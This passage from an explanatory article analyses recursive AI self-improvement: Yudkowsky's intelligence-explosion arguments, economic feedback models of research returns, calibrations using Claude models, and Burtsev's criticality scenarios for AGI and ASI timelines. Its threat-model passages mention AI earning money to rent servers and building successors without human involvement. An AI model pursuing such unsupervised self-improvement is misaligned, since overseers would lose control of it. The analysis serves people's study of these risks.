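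Yudkowsky also thought that adding people to a problem helps surprisingly little. In 1999 Kasparov played an online game against a "World Team" that chose its moves by vote, typically with about 5,000 voters, and he won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which weakens the example substantially. His broader evidence was that the number of scientists had risen enormously, yet the world did not seem to have changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If this is because problems get harder, AI researchers will face the same difficulty, and k will be lower. Another possible cause is poor communication and bureaucracy, which AIs that share their thoughts directly may avoid. Yudkowsky favoured this second explanation but admitted that the sociology of science was not his field.

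### The case for logarithmic returns

The opposing argument starts from the size of search spaces. Suppose a design consists of yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. With 20 choices there are about a million combinations to try, and with 30 about a billion. Adding ten choices therefore takes about a thousand times as much work, so progress grows with the logarithm of the work.

In Yudkowsky's fizzle sequence, log(w), log(w + log(w)) and so on, k follows from the slope of the logarithm, which is 1/w. When w is 1,000, an extra unit of output adds only about 0.001 units to the next round. The sequence levels off almost at once because each round adds only the latest result to the same w. If the work accumulates instead, as in the table above, each gain is smaller than the last but the total keeps rising.

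Blind search is the worst case, though. A good engineer notices regularities and skips most of the combinations, and a better engineer may notice more regularities. The effort needed to find the next improvement then depends on who is searching as well as on how many possibilities there are. Yudkowsky also pointed out that real processes follow many different curves. World output has grown exponentially, for instance, whereas scientific progress may be roughly constant despite exponentially growing effort. He concluded that there is no single law of returns, and that each case is evidence about a different kind of investment. Returns therefore don't have to be logarithmic everywhere, but they could still be logarithmic in AI research.

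### Testing causes instead of extending curves

Yudkowsky proposed stating the supposed causes of a curve and checking whether history contradicts them, rather than simply extending the curve. Researchers would first write each position as a set of formal growth curves, specifying the inputs, the outputs and the past observations that should fit. They would then put the rival positions into a common model. The last and hardest stage would be to start with a wide range of possible curves, give more weight to simple and regular ones, discard or downgrade those that don't fit the historical record, and calculate predictions from the rest.

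Yudkowsky thought human evolution contradicted the hypothesis that every linear gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, because our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold, not a hundredfold. He believed that history ruled out most regular curves that don't lead to an intelligence explosion, but he presented the full calculation as an open problem.

This method allows experiments on small models, but it doesn't allow the final step of Millidge's argument unless someone can explain why k has the value it does. Small models have an advantage over fossils and chips because their improvements feed back into the improver. If a model's gains from self-training shrink each round, it may have run out of problems at the right level, and harder problems would restore the gains. Or its checker may be accepting wrong answers, and a better checker would restore them. An experimenter who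 knows the cause has a reason to expect either the same result in a larger model or a different result.

Yudkowsky suggested that if many simple self-modifying systems got stuck at the same level, they might have met a single hard step with an easier path beyond it. The first system to get past that step would then be the one to worry about. He had little confidence in this advice, but it is a reason not to take much comfort from a low k in small models.

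### Seed AI and deep learning

Yudkowsky's argument is often associated with a "seed AI", a modest program that reads its own source code, finds flaws its programmers missed and rewrites itself. In deep learning, by contrast, engineers write a training program, and the system's abilities end up in billions or trillions of numerical weights that nobody designed. Sceptics argue that a model could not improve itself just by inspecting those weights, because it would have to calculate its errors on examples to know which way to change them, and training already does that. Training a new model can also cost tens of millions to billions of dollars, so each round of self-improvement would be slow and expensive.

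Defenders of the older picture reply that the weights are more like compiled code. The equivalent of source code is the training program, the network's design and the data, and a capable model could improve all of these. It could also write tools for itself, as people who are bad at large logic puzzles have written programs that solve them. Sceptics answer that the quick savings may soon run out and that trying a new training method still takes a lot of computing power.

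The dispute affects the delay per round more than it affects k. Yudkowsky's 2013 description of self-improvement included an AI that writes a new AI or earns money to rent more servers, so deep learning does not make his thesis outdated. But deep learning does weaken his reason for expecting short rounds, which was that an AI could gain a great deal from better code on hardware it already had.

AI companies now use the term recursive self-improvement for the slower process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, traces the progression from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files, and discusses systems that might one day build their own successors. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic expects that each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement.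 In Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense "a present phenomenon".

However, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Recent growth in AI capabilities therefore depends partly on researchers who cannot redesign themselves, and Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law also applies to extrapolating that growth.

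## The economic version: k as a product of elasticities

While people and AI systems both do AI research, a growth curve cannot show how much of the progress comes from AI improving itself. Economists instead split the feedback loop into links and estimate each one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses three links: algorithmic efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces more algorithmic efficiency. Each link has an elasticity, and the product of the three is an economic version of k.

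### The Jones model

The link from research to efficiency rests on a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises a country's productivity. Economists have since applied it to single technologies such as computer chips. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for research effort, it reads

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the benefit of a larger effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate, and if λ is smaller, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from a given effort halves each time efficiency doubles.

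*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that the ratio λ/β, the return to research, r, matters most in the long run. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 20%, r is 2. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

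Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to show why r = 1 is a threshold once AI does all the research. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies of it. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which two copies write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four copies write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The threshold is where the work exactly doubles each time,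 which corresponds to r = 1.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In the toy example, doubling efficiency always doubles research effort. At a real AI company, human researchers and experimental compute also contribute, so the effort may rise by less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two more elasticities to the loop. The first, c, is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The second, u, is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises research effort by u × c percent.

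In the Jones formula, that gain affects the growth rate of A in two opposite ways. The additional effort raises the growth rate by λ × u × c percent, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by β percent. Growth speeds up if λ × u × c is larger than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × u × c > 1

The left-hand side is k, with improvement measured in percentages. If someone makes training 1% more efficient, the loop eventually adds a further k percent, assuming human labour and computing power stay fixed.

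When AI does all the research and effort rises in proportion to efficiency, u × c is 1 and k equals r. Progress would still slow down if r were below 1, so automating research completely is not enough to produce the explosion that Good expected.

Cunningham and colleagues note that a more capable AI model can earn money to buy chips and data. Millidge's argument from scaling laws left this link open. A fuller version of their economic model adds these economic loops to the total that must exceed 1, but their estimate leaves them out because they work more slowly. They also note that the condition covers only the capabilities that help with AI research. Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improved slowly, perhaps because data for them is scarce.

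k could also start above 1 and then fall. Suppose training has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage became free, training would cost half as much as before, so efficiency could never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

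### Two thresholds that both equal 1

A value of 1 in this condition does not mean the same as k = 1 in the chain-reaction model.

| Value | Chain-reaction model | Economic model, outside inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Gains shrink and the total levels off | Growth slows but has no ceiling |
| Exactly 1 | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
| Above 1 | Exponential growth | Growth faster than exponential |

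Part of the difference comes from the units, as in the earlier example of the growing economy, because elasticities compare percentage changes. Something that grows exponentially doubles the same number of times each year, so its k is 1 if progress is measured in doublings.

Progress has no ceiling for another reason. Unlike a neutron, which is gone once it has split an atom, a better algorithm stays in use, and the researchers keep working. In the Jones model, a fixed staff without AI would keep finding improvements forever, though ever more slowly. The chain-reaction formula 1/(1 − k) still holds, but it multiplies the number of doublings this staff would have achieved without AI. With k = 0.5, the staff achieves about twice as many doublings in the long run with AI as without it. Because the number without AI keeps rising forever, the number with AI does too.

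The simplest case is full automation, with progress proportional to effort (λ = 1) and effort proportional to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the workforce but makes the next doubling 2^(1/r) times as much work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows the result when the first doubling takes 100 days.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
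|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 89 days | 63 days | 35 days | 628 days |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 0.8 | 119 days | 200 days | 476 days | 2,461 days |

At r = 1.2, the time per doubling halves after every six doublings, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about 917 days. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. At r = 0.8, the time per doubling itself doubles after every four doublings, but efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in under seven years. Each year's gain in raw units is larger than the last, and only the percentage gain shrinks. The r = 0.8 process would therefore count as supercritical if measured in raw efficiency but subcritical if measured in doublings.

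Progress can still be fast when the value is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in a little under a year. As with Fermi's pile, the speed depends on the length of a round as well as on k.

### Estimates of r

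The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research input. In the US between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r for the whole economy was about 0.27. If AI research had the same r, each doubling under full automation would take more than six times as long as the last.

Software appears to give higher returns. Erdil and colleagues compared efficiency gains in several fields with the growth of research there. For the open-source chess program Stockfish, they converted rating gains into efficiency gains, counting about 100 Elo points as one doubling, and estimated r at about 0.8. For fields with fewer data points, they used a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The table combines the central estimates, as Forethought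 reports them, with the survey's 90% intervals.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a game) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical conditions | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the logic solvers have an interval entirely above 1, and their technology is very different from that of language models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single default value of 1.25 based on this work. That value is the ratio of two numbers, and *GATE* allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of them.

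Forethought also made a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. Median algorithmic efficiency on large problems grew by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7%, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Better prompting and other improvements made after the main training run might as much as double r, and so might entirely new capabilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture. This led them to a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and an AI that improved only its own software would not. At an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at an r of 2, it takes about 70% as long.

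The data behind all these figures are weak. Erdil and colleagues demonstrated this with the US economy, where the records are much better than in AI. Research input and productivity both grew so smoothly that 67 years of data provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would. They could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity. If research does have an effect, r is fairly well determined at about 0.25, but the data do not establish that it does.

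It is also unclear whose work to count. The number of people developing the best chess programs grows faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general, especially while a field is young. Faster input growth means a lower r, so the narrower count gives a lower estimate. For language models, counting only papers on language processing leaves out ideas they rely on from other fields, such as residual connections (shortcuts between layers), which came from image recognition. Counting only staff at AI companies leaves out universities, where research has probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise the estimate of r. For output, researchers often have only an average growth rate for efficiency and have to assume that the rate stayed constant.

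Anson Ho, one of the survey's authors, still found the estimates very uncertain in a February 2026 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, with values on both sides of 1. He also reported an objection from Eth and Davidson that some estimates assume efficiency grows only threefold a year, which may be too slow, and faster growth would raise r.

Some problems would remain even with better data. The Jones model describes economies whose research grows by a few percent a year, while automated research might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The formula puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, even though some experiments cannot start until others have finished. It also treats a better AI as a larger number of researchers, but nobody knows whether a model twice as capable would be worth two copies of the old one or a hundred, which is what k was supposed to measure.

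### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues left that question open and worked out how large u would have to be. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In their formula, capability is the exponential of the index, so each additional point raises capability by the same percentage.

They estimated c at about 6.5 from the relationship between ECI scores and training compute across existing models, which means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assumed that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal increase in training compute, which is not quite right if new algorithms help large models more than small ones.

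They calculated r from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assumed that research effort also triples, because the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. That makes r equal to 1, so the condition becomes 1 × u × 6.5 > 1. For u to exceed the required 0.154, each ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

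To see whether this is happening, the team looked back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

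On these figures k is 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Feedback of that strength is subcritical, but by the formula 1/(1 − k) it would still give a fixed research staff about 2.3 times as many doublings in the long run as without AI.

The 15% and the 9% both depend on the scale of the index, but the comparison between them does not. If each current ECI point were split into two, c would be 13, the threshold would be about 8% per point, the observed gain would be about 4%, and k would still be 0.56. As with the change of unit in Millidge's scaling-law argument, the effects on the two elasticities cancel, even if the scale is stretched unevenly. This largely removes the missing-unit problem that troubled Chalmers, because capability is only an intermediate step between efficiency and research effort. The cancellation does not help if the index measures the wrong abilities, since a model could gain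 several points by improving at subjects that are not useful for AI research.

The paper describes a second way to estimate u, using companies' budgets. Studies from 2023 and 2025 together imply that raising a model's capability by one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. If a company spends its research money efficiently, the effect of those extra copies on total research effort depends on the share of the budget spent on running AI. If that share is one quarter, u would be between about 4% and 8%. For u to reach the threshold, running AI would have to take up just over half of the research budget even at 30%, and all of it at 15%.

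No company publishes that share, and it may be changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute that AI uses for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Such growth also means research effort is rising faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower r. If research effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, r would be about 0.7 and the threshold about 23%.

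### How much AI speeds up research

The weakest number in the calibration is the fourfold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and the other evidence they cite gives quite different figures:

- METR's 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers found that AI tools made them less productive.
- In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
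- Anthropic counted about eight times as many lines of merged code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers in 64% of comparisons of AI research decisions, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

The trend is clearly upward, but these figures measure different things. METR's trial measured what developers achieved, whereas the survey and Anthropic's fourfold figure are self-assessments, so some of the difference between 2025 and 2026 may reflect the change of method. Lines of code measure engineers' output and are a poor guide to how much faster research advances. The fourfold estimate also comes from the documentation for Mythos Preview, so it doesn't quite match the 16-point gap, which ends at Opus 4.8.

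More importantly, all of these studies compare work with AI to work without it or to work in an earlier year, whereas u is the additional benefit of a slightly better model. A team could measure u directly by randomly assigning researchers the new or the old model. The result would also have to cover research as a whole. If human labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing power cannot easily replace it, making engineers four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point.

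However, the 9% is an average, and the most recent points may have been worth more. Suppose productivity took the first 12 of the 16 points to double and only the last four to double again. Each of those four would then have been worth more than 17%, which is above the threshold, although the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

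### How easily the verdict changes

The conclusion depends just as much on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. The calibration's threefold figure covers only the main training run. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows the threshold and k at these rates if c stays at 6.5 and research effort triples each year. Only the 15% threshold comes from Cunningham and colleagues' paper; the other entries are calculated here with their formula.

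| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Threshold per ECI point | k with 4x uplift | k with 2x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.6 | 24% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 50x | 3.6 | 4% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7%. The observed 9% is above that, so the conclusion changes from subcritical to supercritical. If the uplift is twofold, as the upper end of METR's survey suggests, the observed figure is about 4% per point and the process is subcritical again.

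Ho's tenfold figure is uncertain. Published estimates for the main training run range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, mostly because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used. Ho admitted that one of his papers had falsely assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given time, which may have made its estimate up to nine times too high. Tenfold growth would also have made training about a million times more efficient over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he found suspicious because the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. He thinks that better data accounts for much of the gain. If so, the money that companies spend on data should count as research effort, and if that spending is growing faster than threefold a year, including it would lower r. A narrower measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction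 error, has improved much more slowly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

The tenfold figure also can't simply replace the threefold one while everything else stays the same. With c at 6.5, tenfold growth in efficiency would add about 15 ECI points a year. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, and fourfold growth would add another nine points, for a total of 24. But it took more than a year to gain the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If both growth rates are right, c can be at most about 4.3, which raises the threshold back to at least 11%, and the observed 9% is again too low. If training compute has hardly grown, as Ho says of the past year, c can stay at 6.5 and the observed 9% is still high enough to put k above 1. Whether this method puts k above or below 1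 therefore depends partly on how much computing power went into recent models, which the companies that trained them have mostly kept secret.

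## The view that criticality belongs to the whole research system

The economic calibration describes a company as much as a model, since it depends on staff, chips and engineers' reports of their own productivity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, starts from this point. It returns to the chain reaction but assigns the critical number to the whole system that produces the next AI: the current models, the researchers, the computing infrastructure, and the procedures for evaluating and training successors. If Burtsev is right, nobody can find the number by testing a model alone, because the same model could belong to a subcritical system at one company and a supercritical one at another.

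### Gain, closure, hardening and delay

Burtsev defines capability, x, as the average fall in the natural logarithm of the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard of quality. Halving every cost therefore adds about 0.69 to x. He presents x as a local measure of research capability and does not claim that it measures intelligence in general.

The recursive gain, a, is how much more productive research becomes for each unit of x if every useful contribution from AI reaches the next system. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that remains after some contributions fail evaluation or never get into the next model. Frontier hardening, σ, is how much research productivity falls for each unit of x because the remaining improvements are harder to find. The delay, τ, is the time between an improvement and the resulting increase in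 research productivity.

Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2, and capability rises by 0.01. Harder problems then lower research productivity by 2%. At a company where 80% of the potential gain survives, AI raises productivity by 2.4%, which more than makes up for the loss. At another company with the same model, only 30% survives, so AI adds just 0.9% and research slows down.

Closure is different from autonomy. A company whose staff check all of the AI's work can have a high χ if they check it quickly, and a fully automated workflow can have a low one if most of its output fails evaluation. Burtsev adds that χ may fall as the volume of AI-generated work grows, because reviewers and experiments cannot keep up.

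### Deriving the reproduction number

The equation of motion multiplies three factors:

dx/dt = p × f(x) × e^Φ

Here p, which Burtsev writes as r, is the baseline productivity of research. It depends on people, money and chips. The function f(x) falls as problems get harder, and σ is the rate at which its logarithm falls. Φ is the accumulated feedback from AI. It depends on the system's capability τ years ago, and each small rise in that earlier capability adds χa times as much to Φ. Without feedback, Φ is zero and progress is p × f(x).

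Burtsev then supposes that a system is slightly ahead of its expected course and asks whether the lead grows or shrinks. If v is the current speed of progress, the lead changes each year by

−vσ × (lead now) + vχa × (lead τ years ago)

The first term shrinks the lead, because a system that is ahead faces harder problems. The second enlarges it, because such a system is also better at research. With the first term alone, a lead would last 1/(vσ) years on average. While it lasts, it produces new lead at a rate of vχa times its own size per year. Multiplying the rate by the lifetime gives the recursive reproduction number:

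R = χa / σ

Epidemiologists use the same kind of calculation when they multiply infections per day by days of infectiousness to find how many people one patient infects. Each lead produces a new lead R times as large, so R plays the role of k. Burtsev proves that small leads die away when R is below 1 and that some grow when it is above 1, whatever the delay. The result is local. It assumes that a, χ, σ and v change slowly compared with the lead, and it does not establish how far the growth will go.

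### Why speed does not reveal the regime

The speed v cancels out of R, so in this simple model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips makes progress faster but does not make a subcritical system critical. Burtsev's baseline scenario, which has no feedback from AI, takes 24 years to reach AGI. If research were ten times as productive from the start, it would take 2.4 years, but R would still be zero.

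A system can also be supercritical without visibly speeding up. In Burtsev's "weak supercriticality" scenario, R starts at 0.75 and peaks at about 1.06. The system reaches AGI in 12.9 years, at an average speed slightly below its starting speed, so a graph of its capability up to that point would be nearly a straight line. The feedback mostly cancels the slowdown harder problems would otherwise cause.

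A recent estimate for Anthropic shows how hard it is to infer R from speed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, in an assessment Anthropic commissioned, found that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI coding assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

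Suppose that progress in x also doubled. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74, which leaves a factor of 1.15 for everything else. That factor combines extra staff and chips, which speed progress up, with harder problems, which slow it down. If the staff and chips alone would have tripled the pace, harder problems must have cut it by a factor of 2.6. Ignoring the delay, R is then ln 1.74 / ln 2.6, or about 0.58. If staff and chips would have raised the pace only 1.5-fold, the same calculation gives an R of about 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the doubling which regime applies without measuring how fast the problems are getting harder.

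Even in theory, speed and regime are less separate than the cancellation suggests. Burtsev acknowledges that more computing power can raise the closure, strengthen the gain or shorten the development cycle. Extra staff could do the same if a shortage of reviewers keeps χ low.

### The delay sets a speed limit

Above the threshold, a faster research effort does make a lead grow faster, but only up to a limit. As v increases, the growth rate of the lead approaches

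ln(R) / τ

With R at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the limit is about 0.36 per year, or a doubling every 1.9 years. Each round multiplies the lead by 1.2, so a doubling takes 3.8 rounds, and more effort shortens a round only if it reduces the delay. The table gives solutions of Burtsev's equation for these values, with σ at 2 and speeds relative to the start of his scenarios.

| Speed of progress | Doubling time of a lead |
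|---|---|
| Starting speed | 44 years |
| 10 times faster | 6.2 years |
| 100 times faster | 2.3 years |
| No limit on speed | 1.9 years |

At the starting speed, the system is supercritical, but its leads take decades to double, so a few years of data would hardly distinguish it from a subcritical system.

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reached a compatible result with different equations. He treats self-improvement as a series of separate rounds. If each round has a minimum duration, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability then cannot become infinite in a finite time, however quickly the gains grow. The economic formula fits infinitely many doublings into 917 days at r = 1.2 because its feedback is instantaneous.

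Growth can still be faster than exponential. Because x is a logarithm, exponential growth in x already means that efficiency grows as the exponential of an exponential. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would begin as exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as the rounds get shorter, and return to exponential growth, now at machine speed, once the rounds can get no shorter.

Burtsev uses a single delay, but real feedback loops differ in length. Ord roughly estimates that an agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, while improving pretraining takes months and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. A research system might therefore be supercritical only because of its slow loops, as Fermi's pile was. Its average delay would then be a poor guide to how quickly it could run away.

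### How a supercritical phase ends

To model a research paradigm that runs out of ideas, Burtsev gives capability a limit X and sets

f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β, so that σ = β / (X − x)

The exponent β describes how the difficulty builds up and is unrelated to the β in the Jones formula. As x approaches X, σ grows without bound, so R falls to zero if the gain stays finite. In the weak scenario, with X = 1, the system is supercritical only between x = 0.11 and x = 0.30. After that, it keeps the progress it made, but new leads fade again.

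A breakthrough can restart the process. At x = 0.8 in the same scenario, R has fallen to 0.3. If a new architecture then doubled X to 2, the remaining distance would grow from 0.2 to 1.2 and R would rise to 1.8. Progress could therefore come in several bursts, with subcritical periods between them.

The eventual decline follows from the choice of f(x), so it is not evidence that real AI research will run out of ideas. METR's researchers consider several other reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ord points out that whether growth explodes depends on returns at levels the system has not yet reached, so measured values above or below 1 over a limited range are only weak evidence.

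### Laboratories that are supercritical together

Laboratories learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same software, so one laboratory's improvement can make another more productive. Burtsev represents these effects in a matrix. The diagonal entries are the laboratories' own reproduction numbers, and the other entries are how much each laboratory gains from each of the others. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which gains eventually multiply in each round, and it determines whether the network is supercritical. Burtsev states this result for a network without delays.

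Two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and also pick up 0.4 of the other's gains. An improvement of 1 in the first then leads to gains of 0.7 there and 0.4 in the second, for a total of 1.1. In the next round the gains are 0.65 and 0.56, for a total of 1.21. The total keeps growing by a factor of 1.1 per round, although the gains in either laboratory alone would die out. If the second laboratory learned from the first but gave nothing back, the eigenvalue would be 0.7 and the gains would eventually die out. A company that measured only its own feedback could therefore find a value below 1 while the value for the whole industry was above 1.

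Burtsev illustrates this with three invented networks. In the network of closed laboratories, members share little, but the leading one is exactly critical on its own. In the open ecosystem, all the laboratories are individually subcritical and exchange a great deal. The global competition consists of blocs that are also individually subcritical and share unevenly. The years are when the first member of each network reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI), a much higher level of capability than AGI.

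| Network | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 16.53 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 12.58 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 8.97 | 13.42 |

The open ecosystem reaches ASI first despite having the lowest effort. But effort, delay and exchange all differ between the rows, so the table cannot show how much of that lead is due to openness.

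### The scenarios and their invented inputs

The main scenarios follow a single research system and vary only the recursive gain, a. All use a half-year delay, a limit of X = 1 and β = 2. The closure starts at 0.5 and rises along an S-shaped curve, reaching 0.88 at x = 0.2 and 0.99 at x = 0.5. The years below are Burtsev's, and the values of R follow from his formula.

| Scenario | a | R at the start | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
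|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Feedback brings ASI forward far more than AGI. Even at a = 0.5, where R never exceeds 0.18, ASI arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback, while AGI arrives less than three years sooner. At a = 15, the gap between AGI and ASI shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. The delay still matters at a = 15, because without it the same equation would give AGI in a little under three years.

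These dates are not forecasts, and Burtsev does not present them as such. No data constrain a, β or the shape of the closure curve. He chose the values to produce distinct kinds of behaviour. In the last two scenarios, the system is supercritical from the first day because a is above 4. The weak scenario is especially sensitive to these choices. If the closure rose half as steeply, R would peak at about 0.88 and the system would never become supercritical. Raising β from 2 to 3 would also keep the system from becoming supercritical, with R peaking at 0.70.

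Burtsev also set the thresholds by hand, with AGI at x = 0.5 and ASI at x = 0.8. Without feedback, reaching x takes 24x / (1 − x) years, so ASI would take 216 years instead of 96 if its threshold were 0.9, and 56 years if it were 0.7.

The 24-year baseline runs from 2026 to 2050, the median AGI date in an expert survey. A quarter of the answers were 2039 or earlier and a quarter were 2065 or later, so the baseline could as easily have been 13 or 39 years. The baseline is also meant to represent a world without feedback, but experts who expect AGI by 2050 presumably count on some help from AI in research, so adding Burtsev's feedback to their date counts that help twice.

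### What the model adds to the economic condition

The threshold is not new. If x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and research gets harder as in the Jones formula, then σ equals the Jones exponent β, the realised gain χa equals λ × u × c, and R equals r × u × c, which is the economic version of k. Burtsev acknowledges that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition. Their model also combines several feedback loops through the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but their loops run through algorithms, chips and data, while his run between laboratories. The September 2026 version of their paper does not cite Burtsev's paper, which has so far drawn little published response.

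The delay is a more substantial addition. The economic condition shows whether growth will speed up but not how long a round takes, while Burtsev's formula gives a maximum growth rate from R and τ. But Cunningham and colleagues have at least rough estimates for most of their quantities, and Burtsev has none for a, χ or σ.

On his account, the research system in a self-training experiment on a small model consists of the model, the checker and the training program. The experiment can measure the reproduction number of that system. To apply the result to a company, a researcher would need to know how the company's gain, closure and hardening differ from those in the experiment, not just the difference in model size.

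Separating closure from gain does not change the present value of R, which depends only on their product. A correct measurement of u would already include the losses in evaluation and integration. But χ cannot exceed 1, so measuring it would show how much R could rise through better procedures alone. If k is now 0.56, as the economic calibration suggests, and half of the potential gain survives, as Burtsev assumes, perfect closure would raise k to 1.12 without a more capable model. If 80% already survives, perfect closure would raise k only to 0.70.

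## What small systems show when they improve themselves

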